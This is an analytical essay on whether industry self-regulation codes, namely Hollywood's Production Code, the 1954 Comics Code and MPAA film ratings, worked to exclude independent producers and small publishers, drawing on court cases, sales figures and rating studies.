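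Howard Hughes, who produced films independently of the majors, was a member of the association, by then renamed the Motion Picture Association of America. In 1946 he sued it to stop it from revoking the seal for *The Outlaw*, his western about Billy the Kid, which prominently featured its star, Jane Russell.

Hughes alleged that the association's members and the companies working with them made up more than 95% of the industry, and that over 90% of theatres refused films without a seal. The majors had interests in only 17% of theatres, so most of the theatres that refused must have belonged to others. Hughes claimed that the association threatened to cut off independent theatres' supply of approved films if they showed anything else. Such a threat would have let the majors close theatres they did not own to unapproved films.

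Breen's office asked Hughes for changes to his script in 1940 and refused to approve the finished film in March 1941. Hughes appealed to the association's directors and cut more footage, and the film received its seal that May. The certificate also required him to submit all his advertising for approval, and the court dispute was about that condition.

The advertising reviewers had approved 187 of 202 still photographs and 26 newspaper advertisements, but had rejected 20 other advertisements. Some were drawings that emphasised Russell's breasts. Others claimed that audiences would see the film exactly as Hughes shot it, which was false because censors in several states and cities had demanded cuts beyond those the association wanted. Hughes used rejected advertisements anyway, along with some he had never submitted.

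Bright refused to issue the injunction. He wrote that Hughes could not keep the benefit of the seal while breaking its conditions. If the seal was part of an illegal conspiracy, as Hughes claimed, a court should not help him keep it. Bright also considered the members' promise not to distribute unapproved films a reasonable restraint, because it served the association's proper aim of keeping pictures decent.

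Bright found no proof that the Code had closed any theatres to unapproved films. Hughes could not name one exhibitor or distributor that had refused a film for lack of a seal, and the papers in the case showed that many unsealed films were playing around the country. Bright did not say which theatres were showing them. His description would have fit even a few small houses, which would have been a poor substitute for the first-run theatres of Chicago or New York.

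The case is weak evidence for Piepenburg's claim that the Code was an effective weapon against independent producers. Hughes's film had a seal when he sued, so no theatre had yet had to decide whether to show it without one. The ruling settled only his request for a temporary order, and his claim for damages was still pending, as the Showmen's Trade Review (1946) reported. Bright also found no sign that the reviewers had discriminated against Hughes. The association did eventually revoke the seal.

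Hughes claimed to have invested $2 million in *The Outlaw*, the only film he had produced since 1941. A producer who depended on a single film had more reason to give in to the reviewers than a studio with thirty films a year, which could absorb a delay to one of them. This was true even if the reviewers treated everyone alike.

### A boycott that the Supreme Court condemned

Five years earlier, the Supreme Court had dealt with a private code for dresses in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's members made women's clothes and wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs and selling the copies for less. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs.

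Members registered their designs with the Guild, which sent shoppers into stores to look for copies. Its tribunals decided whether a garment was a copy. The Guild listed uncooperative retailers on red cards, and members could not sell to them. It inspected its members' accounts and once fined a member $1,500 for breaking the rules. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

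These threats worked because most stores needed the Guild's dresses. Its 176 manufacturers sold more than 60% of women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more. The Guild argued that its programme was reasonable and protected manufacturers, workers, retailers and customers from copying. The Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission did not have to hear evidence for this, just as it would not have to hear evidence that a cartel's prices were reasonable. Even if copying were unlawful, the Guild could not use a boycott to stop it.

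The Guild and the film association both approved their members' products, ran their own appeals and, at least for a time, used financial penalties. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency", and Piepenburg similarly calls Breen's office the private government of the film industry.

The Guild admitted that it boycotted retailers to destroy competition from copies, and the Commission made findings about thousands of stores. Hughes alleged the same kind of pressure on theatres but could not prove it. The film association could also argue that it objected to what a film showed, whoever had made it, whereas the Guild's target was by definition a competitor.

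Bright's reasoning is still hard to reconcile with the earlier decision, which his opinion does not discuss. The Supreme Court had just refused to let a good purpose excuse a boycott, yet Bright excused the promise not to distribute unapproved films partly because the association had a good purpose. Hughes would have had a much stronger case if he had found theatre owners willing to testify that the majors had threatened them.

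### After the studios gave up their theatres

If the Code's power came from the studios' theatres, it should have weakened once the studios no longer owned them. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that a studio's ownership of theatres was not illegal in every case, and it sent the question of whether the studios had to sell them back to the trial court. In *United States v Paramount Pictures Inc et al*, a decree of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Paramount agreed to separate its theatre business from its film business and to give up its interest in at least 774 theatres. The other majors followed over the next decade, and Loew's was the last to finish.

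Some films without a seal did reach theatres in these years. The director Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue* (1953), a comedy about a young woman who discusses her virginity openly, and then *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955), in which Frank Sinatra played a heroin addict. Neither had a seal, but both did well at the box office, and Sinatra received an Oscar nomination. Piepenburg names *Some Like It Hot* (1959) as another success that did not pass the Code.

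This is what one would expect if theatre ownership had enforced the Code, but it's a rough test. Bright noted that films without seals had played somewhere before 1948, so a better test would compare how many first-run theatres such films reached before and after the studios sold their theatres. Three well-known successes cannot show this, because people remember them for having succeeded. They also had a famous director or famous stars, which most independent producers could not afford. Loew's still had its theatres when Preminger released both of his films.

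Several other things changed at about the same time:

- Television took much of the audience, and the studios made fewer films, which left theatres with dates to fill.
- Audiences after the war wanted more realism, and foreign films offered it along with more sex.
- The Supreme Court extended the First Amendment's protection of free speech to films in 1952, and later rulings weakened the state and city censors. As the threat of censorship faded, so did the studios' original reason for having a code.

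The rulings that Piepenburg stresses came in 1957, 1964 and 1965, too late to explain Preminger's bookings. They mostly help explain why the association replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968. Television and the 1952 ruling came early enough to have affected the bookings, and the sequence of events does not separate their effects from those of the theatre sales. It is also unclear whether the sales helped independent producers in general. La Croix (2023), in *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*, calls the overall effect on these producers and on the variety of films complex.

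The association was also losing control of the Code's terms. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a compilation of the Code's text and changes, records a revision in December 1956. The association probably found the Code easier to relax once its members could no longer impose it on theatres.

### The Code or the theatres?

Piepenburg argues that the Code restricted independent producers because the majors controlled both approval and the best theatres. The main evidence for unequal treatment is a 1946 complaint by Mary Pickford, the actress and co-owner of United Artists, that the Code favoured the five majors. She knew the business well, but her company depended on independent films and so had a motive to complain. Breen's letters to producers survive, and counting the changes he asked independents and majors to make to similar scenes would provide better evidence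 than opinion.

The opposing view is that the theatres excluded independents and the Code added little. The Year Book of Motion Pictures (1947) states that any producer, foreign or domestic, could use the review service without joining the association, and that more and more were doing so. The association's publicity is a biased source, but Hughes's case confirms that an independent could get a seal, and the rejection figures suggest that most did. An independent with an approved film still had to get it into the majors' theatres, where block-booking and favours to large circuits worked against it.

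Film output is also evidence against the idea that the Code drove small companies out. By the 1920s, eight large companies made about 90% of American films, according to Piepenburg, so the industry was already concentrated before anyone enforced the Code. In the 1943–44 season, the eight companies in the Paramount case released 260 of 397 features, according to a table in the Motion Picture Herald. Three small distributors, Republic, Monogram and PRC, released the other 137, or about 35%. Without westerns, their share falls to 22%.

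These figures come from different sources and may not count films the same way. Most of the small companies' films were low-budget, and many played in small theatres, so their share of revenue was much lower than their share of titles. But the figures show no decline in small companies' output under the Code.

The Code probably had more effect on what independents could sell than on how many of them survived. A small producer could rarely match a major's stars, sets or theatres. One of the few ways it could compete was to offer something the majors would not, such as franker treatment of sex or crime, and the Code kept much of that material out of the best theatres. The Code cost the majors money because it restricted their films too, but they had other attractions to sell.

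Importers had a particular difficulty because they could only cut a finished French or Italian film, while an American producer could change a scene in the script after hearing from Breen. From December 1944 to January 1949, the association printed a foreword to the Code claiming that most foreign films shown in American theatres conformed to it. That doesn't show that conforming was easy, because films that could not conform may never have reached a theatre. Measuring this loss would require a list of the films that importers considered and turned down.

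## Comics rules that banned a rival's best-selling titles

Hollywood's Production Code limited what independent producers could sell but left their main business intact. The Comics Code banned horror comics, the speciality of Entertaining Comics (EC), a small New York publisher owned by William Gaines. EC joined the code's association at the end of 1954 and stopped publishing comic books about a year later.

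The Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held its comics hearings in New York in April and June 1954. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist, blamed comics for youth crime, though most other experts disagreed (Hastings, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, 2022). Gaines testified the same day as Wertham and defended a cover showing a woman's severed head as in good taste for a horror comic. In *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1955), the subcommittee rejected government censorship and told the industry to police itself, warning that "other ways and means" would be found if it failed.

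### The vote at Gaines's meeting

Gaines called the meeting that led to the code. A few weeks after the hearings, with many wholesalers refusing his comics, he invited other publishers to discuss a new association. According to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*, a chapter on the end of the comics controversy, he wanted the association to improve the industry's public relations, head off legislation, and work with educators and psychologists to study whether comics caused delinquency. The nine publishers present first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. Gaines said this wasn't what he had in mind and walked out.

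The chapter takes this story from a biography of Gaines and a trade-press report. It does not name the nine publishers or give their reasons, so readers cannot tell how many of them sold such titles themselves. *The Other Guys* is a collector's history of horror comics by Lawrence Watt-Evans. He warns that earlier writers relied too much on Gaines, who saw everything from EC's side.

The chapter also claims that the vote would have eliminated EC's best-selling comics, which is probably too strong. The Senate report lists nine EC titles in the spring of 1954, and only two of them, *Crime SuspenStories* and *The Vault of Horror*, contained any of the three words. *Tales from the Crypt* and *The Haunt of Fear* could have kept their names. A publisher can also rename a series, though it loses some readers who no longer recognise it on the newsstand. The other publishers needed a rule about what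 was inside the comics to put EC out of the horror business.

### What the code banned, and who sold it

In September the publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America. Its president, John Goldwater, was co-publisher of Archie Comics, whose main character was a teenager. Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, agreed to run the code only if members canceled their horror and terror comics. Members dropped 35 titles before the association adopted any written rules.

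The code followed on October 26 and kept two of the three banned words, according to *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, History Matters' online copy of the text. The table compares the code with the first vote and with a New York law of May 1955, which also banned "sex". The last column is based on a count of the titles in the Senate list, with companies grouped if they had the same owners.

| Word in title | Gaines's meeting, 1954 | Comics Code, October 1954 | New York law, 1955 | Publishing groups using it, spring 1954 |
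|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Banned | Allowed with restraint, but never alone on a cover or in much larger letters | Banned | 10 |
| Horror | Banned | Banned | Banned | 6 |
| Terror | Banned | Banned | Banned | 4 |

The count leaves out *Classics Illustrated*, which sold a comic-book version of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*.

The publishers may have relaxed the rule on "crime" because more of them used the word. One was Lev Gleason, whose *Crime Does Not Pay* had set the pattern for the genre. EC was its "most zealous imitator", according to Pratt Institute Libraries' *Shocking Tales*. Another possible reason is that a crime story is easier to make respectable than a vampire story, since it can end with the criminal in prison, as the code required. The concession may not have helped much, since crime comics virtually disappeared too, according to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund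 (CBLDF), which campaigns against censorship of comics.

The clauses on content did more damage to EC. They banned all scenes of horror, and any scene with the walking dead, torture, vampires, ghouls, cannibalism or werewolves. An EC story that the senators discussed, in which an orphan with vampire foster parents turns out to be a werewolf, contained two of the banned elements. Another clause banned anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code", which gave Murphy wide discretion over the rest.

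Several large publishers gave up little under the code. Archie, Dell and National, the publisher of Superman and Batman, had no titles that used the banned words. National published *House of Mystery* and a few crime series, but they were a small part of its 40 titles. By contrast, five of EC's nine titles were crime or horror. Critics of limits on open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, similarly fear a ban on products that rivals sell and the companies writing the rules mostly don't.

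However, some other large publishers did sell horror. Atlas, the forerunner of Marvel, had 64 titles, including *Adventures into Weird Worlds* and *Uncanny Tales*, and one of its stories was among the Senate report's examples of gore. Harvey published *Tomb of Terror*. Atlas and Harvey accepted the same rules, but they could still sell their westerns, romances or children's comics. The code therefore seems to have favoured broad publishers over specialised ones more than incumbents over newcomers.

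### Why a wholesaler would want the seal

Film studios owned theatres, but few comics publishers had similar control over outlets. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, thirteen national distributors handled comic books. They advanced money to publishers and decided how many copies each wholesaler would get. The printer shipped the copies directly to the wholesalers, about 950 independent firms and 400 branches of the American News Company. Each wholesaler made up a mixed bundle of magazines for every newsdealer on its route, and the dealer paid for the bundle and returned what it didn't sell. A comic left out of the bundle did not reach the newsstand.

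A newsdealer in a big city might carry 600 to 1,000 titles and had no time to read them. The committee also thought it impractical to make 1,350 wholesale businesses act as censors. The seal made screening easier for both, because a clerk could look for a stamp on the cover. This gave wholesalers a reason to prefer approved comics even if no publisher had asked them to. Websites similarly kept their largest vendors after the European privacy law took effect.

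Wholesalers also faced legal risk. By July 1955 thirteen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. In New York an offender faced a year in prison, a $500 fine or both. Parents and local newspapers were complaining too, and a wholesaler that supplied hundreds of other magazines had little to gain by defending a ten-cent comic.

Canada's experience suggests how much wholesalers mattered. Its parliament made crime comics illegal in 1949, and according to the Senate report, they almost vanished from newsstands within a year or so and then came back. The authorities could not prosecute publishers in the United States, customs officials were unable or unwilling to act as censors, and the public stopped watching the newsstands. A private code did not need the same vigilance, because wholesalers enforced it with every delivery.

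It is unclear whether publishers arranged these refusals. Several distributors belonged to the association, but Goldwater said they would not block comics without the seal, because doing so might be illegal. He had reason to worry, since in 1941 the Supreme Court had condemned the dress manufacturers' boycott of uncooperative stores. A court might well have seen the same offence if the distributors had agreed among themselves to refuse EC, but there was no agreement to condemn if each refused separately out of fear of parents and prosecutors. Distributors still refused Gaines's comics without the seal after he sent them a questionnaire attacking the code, but that doesn't show that they had agreed to.

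Some publishers had close ties to distributors. Paul Sampliner, the president of Independent News, was a part-owner of National, which published 40 of the 65 titles Independent handled. Atlas had its own distributor, while EC relied on Leader News, which carried just 24 titles. In a reader's comment on a 2010 post on the economics site Econlib, the journalist Franklin Harris suspected that the code was a cover for collusion, and that National's control of distribution gave it leverage over newsstands. Although the ownership is documented, the collusion is his inference. Independent News sold through independent wholesalers, so it could not simply order them to drop EC.

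### EC with and without the seal

Gaines announced on September 14, six weeks before the code's adoption, that he was cancelling his crime and horror comics. He put the cost at $250,000 a year and told the press that parents seemed to want the titles cancelled, as TIME's *Horror on the Newsstands* also reported. An editorial in the last issues gave readers a different explanation, complaining of hysterical charges and saying it would be a "miracle" if their copy ever reached the newsstands.

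Wholesalers were already refusing EC's comics when Gaines called his meeting, so the code's clauses on vampires and titles did not end his horror line. But they made it much harder for him to revive it or for anyone else to start one.

Gaines replaced the cancelled comics with what he called a "clean, clean line" and at first stayed out of the association. He said it had to prove its sincerity with a code that eliminated crime and horror comics altogether. This demand was stricter than the code the association adopted, and it was easy for Gaines to make because he had already dropped his own crime and horror titles. He joined when distributors would not carry even his new comics without the seal, saying he had to choose between closing his offices and joining "this censorship body".

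Even with the seal, EC's comics were "untouchable", according to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*, and after ten months of disputes with Murphy its publisher cancelled the line and resigned from the association. Murphy's decisions were final on everything from covers to captions, and every member had promised to accept them. He also corrected other publishers' comics. By late December 1954 his office had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and had 5,656 drawings replaced, or about 14 an issue.

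Gaines kept *Mad*, EC's humour comic, on sale despite the code by turning it into a magazine. WNYC's *Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency* says he did so to escape the new restrictions, though he may have had other reasons. Changing the format would not have protected a horror title from New York's law, which counted magazines that told stories in pictures as comic books. But it was enough for satire, and *Mad* outlasted the rest of EC's list by decades.

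### Dell sells without a seal

Dell, the largest publisher of comic books, never joined the association. It sold 435 million copies in 1953, 40 million more than the year before. Estimates of the whole industry's monthly sales in 1953 range from 68 million to 90 million, which would give Dell between 40% and 53% of the market. The association claimed in September 1954 to represent 90% of the industry's output, which can't have been true if Dell's figures were even roughly right.

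Dell had a commercial reason to stay out of the association: it already had a good name and would gain little from a seal that gave the same assurance to its competitors. Its vice president, Helen Meyer, told the senators that Dell had refused to join an earlier association in 1948 because a shared seal would have let crime publishers use Dell as an umbrella, since newsdealers had no time to look inside the comics. In 1954 Dell's publisher, George Delacorte, again refused to ally the company with publishers whose comics he considered less worthy.

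Staying out did hurt Dell somewhat, as Delacorte complained that people had begun to suggest that comics without the seal were "bad". In March 1955 Dell started printing its own "Pledge to Parents". Unlike a newcomer, a publisher of Dell's size could use its trademark in place of the seal.

Comics without the seal remained on sale. In 1956 a citizens' committee in Cincinnati rated 268 comics and found at least some objection to 105 of the 203 with the seal (52%), but to only 10 of the 65 without it (15%). Many of the 65 were probably Dell's or *Classics Illustrated*, whose publisher had also refused to join, saying its products were not comic books.

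Dell sold comics without the seal, while EC failed despite having it, so the seal alone didn't decide which comics wholesalers would carry. A publisher's reputation and size also mattered. A wholesaler could hardly refuse Dell, which supplied a large share of what children bought, but could easily do without EC's nine titles. The rule was therefore most likely to shut out small publishers that wholesalers distrusted or didn't know.

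### How big was the crash?

Comic-book sales fell by about half in the same period. The media historian Shawna Kidman (2015) writes in *Self-Regulation through Distribution* that more than half of the publishers had closed by 1956. Figures for the number of titles and copies vary by source.

| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 364 (July 1954) | 293 (May 1956) | *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
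| Titles | 650 (1954) | 250 (1956) | David Hajdu, quoted by the CBLDF |
| Titles | about 600 (early 1950s) | about 200 (1956) | Kidman |
| Copies sold a month | 90 million (1953) | 40 million (end of 1955) | *Printers' Ink*, a trade magazine, in *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* |
| Copies sold a month | 80 million (1954) | 40 million (1955) | Kidman |

The number of titles fell by either a fifth or about two thirds, depending on the count used. The higher starting figures may include items that others would not count as separate titles. The Senate list of 676 includes 103 numbered volumes of *Classics Illustrated* and its junior series as separate titles, along with Dell comics published once a year.

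Publishers are just as hard to count. The same list has 112 companies, but Martin Goodman and his wife owned 31 of them, which together made up Atlas. Three months after the association began, the trade counted 31 publishers, of which 28 had joined the association. The apparent collapse from 112 to 31 mostly reflects how publishers organised their businesses.

The figures on copies agree better, and they limit how much of the crash the bans could have caused directly. Crime and horror comics made up about a quarter of the 80 million comics sold each month, or about 20 million copies. Even if all those sales had disappeared and no reader had bought another comic instead, the loss would explain only half of the fall to 40 million. The rest of the fall, at least 20 million copies a month, must have had another cause. The public campaign, which began before the code, could have caused some of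 it by putting parents off comics in general.

### Distribution, television and American News

Kidman argues that trouble in the market helped bring about the code, rather than the other way round. In her account, cheap access to distributors made it easy to start a comics company, but distribution later caused many of the industry's problems. The public controversy was one problem among several. The code stabilised the business by letting the largest publishers and distributors take control and push smaller competitors aside.

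One likely source of trouble was an oversupply of comics. According to the Senate report, the number of titles rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 650 in 1953. The report's revenue estimates rose from $41 million to $90 million over the same period, but they aren't evidence of growing demand. The committee assumed that every title sold half of a 300,000-copy print run, so its estimates would have risen with the number of titles whether or not people were buying more.

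Sales per title would be a better test of whether there was a glut, but the result depends on which count of titles is right for 1954. In 1948 about 270 titles sold 50 million copies a month, or about 185,000 each. If 650 titles shared monthly sales of 80 million in 1954, each sold about 123,000, a third less than in 1948. If there were only 364 titles, the average was about 220,000, which would show no sign of a glut.

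Publishers were vulnerable to a small drop in sales. A typical publisher needed to sell about 65% of a print run to break even. A title that sold 210,000 of its 300,000 copies (70%) would start losing money if it lost one buyer in seven, because sales would fall to 180,000 (60%). A large publisher could carry such a title for some months or cancel it and keep others. Small publishers told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1955 that only "the bigger fellows" were making money.

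Historians also blame television. It surely competed for children's time and may explain why sales did not recover, but it is less convincing as the cause of a sudden halving between 1954 and 1955. Television had been spreading for several years by then, yet Dell's sales grew by a tenth in 1953, the year *Printers' Ink* gives as the industry's peak.

American News collapsed later still, giving up national magazine distribution in 1957 and leaving its customers to find space with other distributors. In 1954 it had distributed 287 of the 676 titles on the Senate list, including Dell's, through its own branches. Its collapse can't explain the crash two years earlier, but it could explain later closures and the lack of new firms after 1957, which critics might otherwise blame on the code.

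### Motive and effect

Some evidence suggests that the larger publishers meant to target EC. They voted on the title words with Gaines in the room, and Goldwater later said that most members had joined to clean up the few publishers "that were giving comic books a bad name". Kidman says the association deliberately shaped its response to give larger publishers more power over smaller ones.

Publishers who only wanted to head off legislation would have adopted the same rules. The senators had spent three days on crime and horror comics, and New York's legislators banned the same words without needing encouragement from EC's competitors. To head off such laws, publishers had to give up what the legislators objected to, and members dropped 35 of their own titles to do it. They also had a reason to distrust Gaines that was unrelated to his sales. According to the 1948 association's lawyer, Gaines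 had left the group rather than meet its standards. Minutes or letters in which publishers discussed EC's market share would be much better evidence of an anticompetitive motive than the vote.

The evidence of the code's effect is stronger, though it concerns a kind of comic more than the number of firms. Horror comics almost disappeared from newsstands, and a small publisher could no longer enter the business with the one product that had let EC compete with Superman. It is impossible to know how many firms would have survived without the code, because many were already in difficulty.

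Publishers could sell comics that broke the code once a new outlet opened, which supports the idea that distribution had kept the ban in place. In 1972 they began selling directly to specialist comics shops, which could not return unsold copies. The Econlib post, drawing on a history of the period, reports that these shops provided 6% of Marvel's gross sales in 1979 and 50% by 1985. In these shops, the lack of a seal even became an attraction.

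According to the post, shops catering to horror readers took so long to appear because children depended on their parents for money and transport, so a specialist shop selling what parents disliked had few customers until enough adults were buying comics. If so, the wholesalers were mostly passing on parents' wishes, and a horror publisher in 1955 would have struggled to find buyers even with a distributor willing to carry its comics.

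## Whether film raters favour the big studios

A rule that is the same for every firm can still favour incumbents if the people who apply it do. The Comics Code banned vampires and werewolves by name, so a publisher could tell from the text which of its titles broke the rules. Other codes leave more to judgement. If a rule depends on how intense a scene is, a reviewer who admires a famous director or worries about annoying a large studio may be more lenient. A small firm that is treated more strictly can't point to any clause that harms it.

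The American film ratings, which replaced the Production Code in 1968, are a good case for testing whether raters favour the big studios. They forbid nothing, and researchers can compare the raters' decisions with an outside measure of what the films contain.

### How a film gets its rating

Like the Production Code, the ratings began under a legislative threat. In 1967 a US Senate resolution proposed a committee of five senators to study film classification. The next year the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling minors tickets to certain sexual films, and struck down a vaguer Dallas ordinance. The federal judge Lasker (1970) wrote in *Tropic Film Corp. v. Paramount Pictures Corp* that the industry took the two rulings to mean that a carefully drafted ordinance might survive. The trade associations of the studios, theatre owners and film importers announced the ratings that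 October. The book chapter *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* calls the system "a holding action" against censorship from outside the industry.

A G film is open to everyone, and PG and PG-13 are warnings to parents. Children under 17 need a parent or guardian to see an R film, and theatres may not admit anyone 17 or under to an NC-17 film. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, NC-17 replaced the X rating in 1990, by which time X had come to mean pornography.

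Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the association runs the rating board as an independent division, and the association's chairman appoints the board's head with the agreement of the theatre owners. The raters must be parents with no other ties to the entertainment industry, and the association keeps most of their names secret to protect them from pressure. Members must submit every film they intend for American theatres. Other companies can choose whether to submit a film, and if they do, they can reject the rating and release the film unrated.

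The raters watch the finished film, vote, discuss it and agree on a rating. Some rules are almost mechanical. A film that uses a harsh sexual swear word once gets at least a PG-13, and a second use makes it an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote for PG-13 because they think most parents would find the word acceptable in context. For violence, the raters have to decide whether it is realistic, extreme or persistent, and the rules don't define these words.

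A company that appeals can ask only for the next less restrictive rating. The appeals board can change a rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it clearly wrong. The table compares the board Lasker described in 1970 with the largest number of votes possible under the 2020 rules, which allow one vote per organisation. It assumes the association has six members, as it did in 2018.

| Who holds the votes | 1970 | 2020 |
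|---|---|---|
| The studios' association and its members | 13 | 7 |
| Theatre owners and their association | 8 | 9 |
| Importers, producers and independent companies | 4 | 5 |
| People from outside the film business | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 25 |

An appeal needs two-thirds of the votes, which is 17 if all 25 members vote. In 1970 nobody could have reached two-thirds without at least five votes from the studios' side, but by 2020 an independent could in principle win without any. Few hearings are likely to have full attendance, though, and the quorum of nine must include at least three people chosen by the studios and three chosen by the theatre owners, but need not include anyone from an independent company.

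### Fees and lost audiences

The rating board is funded by fees from the companies whose films it judges. Small firms pay lower rating fees, because the fee depends on what the film cost to make and on the submitter's yearly income from distributing films. An appeal costs a tenth of the rating fee or $250, whichever is higher. But every company must file its appeal at least 25 business days before the film opens, which is harder for a small distributor that finishes a film late.

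A restrictive rating can cost a film far more than the rating fee. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *The Art of Appealing MPAA Film Ratings*, an R rating can also deter adults who expect to find the film offensive. NC-17 films face limits on television and print advertising, and some theatres are reluctant to show them. Independents usually submit their films anyway, because unrated films are also hard to market and distribute.

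The size of the loss is uncertain. Piepenburg quotes a finding by the economists Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae that films rated G, PG or PG-13 earned $67 million on average at the US box office from 2000 to 2011, against $34 million for those rated R or NC-17. But studios have good reason to aim their most expensive films at audiences that include teenagers, so some of the difference comes from budgets and stars. Some films may benefit from an R rating. Kraft and Rao (2024) argue that a studio can use the rating to signal quality, since accepting it shows that the studio is willing to give up part of the audience.

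### The gap between studio and independent films

David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson tested the raters for unequal treatment in *The Ratings Game* (*Organization Science*, 2011). They used 2,404 films reviewed by Kids-in-Mind, a website for parents that has no part in the official ratings. It describes the sex, violence and language in each film and scores them numerically. This let them compare the official ratings of films with similar content and see whether the distributor, producer or director made a difference.

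Films distributed by the association's members received more lenient ratings than independent films with the same level of content. So did films whose producers and directors were better connected in the industry. Directors who had made R-rated films before tended to get stricter ratings.

Reports of the study give two figures for the gap. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*, big-studio films on the borderline between PG-13 and R were 26% less likely to receive an R. Sorenson said in a 2010 press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies*, that an independent film with a moderate score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R as a studio film. If 40 of 100 independent films got an R, about 30 of 100 similar studio films would get one by the first figure, and 20 by the second. The first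 is safer to use, since Sorenson offered the second only as an example of what might happen.

In the study's sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more at the box office than those rated R. If a borderline film would earn $10 million with an R and $17.6 million with a PG-13, an independent distributor with a 40% chance of an R could expect $14.6 million. A studio 26% less likely to get an R could expect about $15.4 million, so the independent would expect to earn about 5% less. If the independent were twice as likely as the studio to get an R, it would expect to earn about 9% less. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the rating causes the whole 76% difference. Even so, a loss of a few per cent matters to a film with a thin margin, though it is much smaller than the loss to a producer shut out of the first-run theatres in the 1940s.

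### Influence, reputation or better editing

Waguespack and Sorenson suggested three causes: the influence of powerful studios and film-makers, a halo effect in which raters trust familiar names, and typecasting, in which raters expect a director to make the same kind of film again. Only influence closely fits the critics' claim that incumbents use a code against rivals. Typecasting can hurt a famous director as much as an unknown one. A halo effect would help incumbents without anybody intending it, and might persist even if the raters were paid differently or appointed by someone else.

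Studios may also be better at cutting films to get the rating they want. A second swear word usually moves a film from PG-13 to R, so removing one word can change the rating while barely changing the film's score. The rules let a company submit several versions, and the head of the rating board can give advice on a script or a single scene before the film is finished. A studio that goes through this many times a year should learn what works. In the 1992 Los Angeles Times article *Honey, I Had to Shrink My Movie*, the producer of a $30 million Paramount film said that "we had to take out very little" to get an R. If this skill explains the gap, the raters are treating everyone alike, but newcomers are still at a disadvantage until they learn it.

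The scores may also miss tone. Sorenson compared *Lost in Translation*, an independent film rated R, with *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy rated PG-13, and thought them equally risqué. The raters have to consider each film as a whole, and parents may well accept a joke in a comedy that would bother them in a drama. If independent films more often seem more adult than their scores suggest, part of the gap is due to tone rather than to the distributor.

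Independents may also be less keen to avoid an R. Kraft and Rao used the subtitles of thousands of films to control for content, and found that studios were more likely to seek an R when it was more valuable as a signal. That value depends on what audiences can learn from other sources, such as reviews, so an R may be more useful for a small film without stars than for a sequel. However, Kraft and Rao studied why studios seek an R and did not repeat the comparison between members and independents.

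The best test would compare the ratings of the first version of each film submitted. If studio films got milder ratings than other films with the same content at that stage, better editing in response to the raters could not explain the difference. The association may keep a copy of every version submitted, but the raters' ballots are confidential, so outsiders cannot run the test without the association's help.

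### What the courts required

Distributors and film-makers challenged X ratings in three cases between 1970 and 1995, on different legal grounds.

The first case concerned *Tropic of Cancer*, a sexually explicit film that Paramount distributed. Its director, Joseph Strick, and the company that co-owned it claimed that the studios and theatre owners had agreed not to handle the film without an X rating, and that this was an illegal group boycott. They did not argue that the X was wrong for the film. They said 47% of theatres refused X films. The defendants replied that the figure came from an outdated survey and that theatres would have refused such an explicit film anyway.

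Lasker refused a preliminary injunction because the parties disagreed about most of the facts and money could compensate for any loss. He also thought the boycott claim was unlikely to succeed, because the system had clear standards and an appeals process that nobody had used for this film. He distinguished the dress manufacturers' boycott, which aimed to destroy competition, from the ratings, which informed the public.

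Another of his reasons was that members faced no penalty for ignoring the ratings, and he noted that one large theatre company did so. That reason is weaker now because the 2020 rules let the association and the theatre owners suspend a distributor from the system for up to 90 days, and bar members from showing a film in American theatres without a rating.

In 1990 the distributor Miramax and the director Pedro Almodóvar asked a New York court to change the X rating for *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* to an R. Seven raters had unanimously chosen X, and the appeals board had split evenly, which left the rating in place. In *Miramax Films Corp. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, Judge Ramos (1990) dismissed the case. He required evidence of clear and intentional discrimination, and Miramax's examples of R-rated films with similar scenes did not meet that standard. He considered its claim that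 the raters were prejudiced against foreign films and independent distributors to be only conjecture.

Ramos called the ratings a form of censorship, criticised their tolerance of violence and objected that no child psychiatrists or other professionals advised the raters. He also warned the association that proof of discrimination against a group of film-makers might well give that group a case for restraint of trade.

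Maljack, an independent company, came closer to making that case. It had refused to cut *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*, given up the film's X rating and released it unrated, which kept it out of many theatres. In a lawsuit for breach of contract, Maljack claimed that films from the association's members had received an R with as much violence or more. The trial court dismissed the claim, but an appeals court revived it in 1995 without deciding whether it was true. The appeals court reasoned that every contract carries a duty of good faith, so Maljack could expect the raters to judge its film by its content and not by whether Maljack was a member. According to Lexplug's summary, *Maljack Productions v. Motion Picture Association of America*, the court expected the claim to be difficult to prove.

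*The Ratings Game* came too late for these plaintiffs, and would not have been enough by itself, because a gap across 2,404 films does not show that the raters treated any particular film unfairly, or that they did so on purpose. Courts have found it easier to help independents when the harm was more direct. In 2003 a federal judge lifted the association's ban on sending screeners, the copies that studios give to awards voters, because the ban would significantly harm independent films, as Film Threat's *Indies Defeat the MPAA* (2003) reported.

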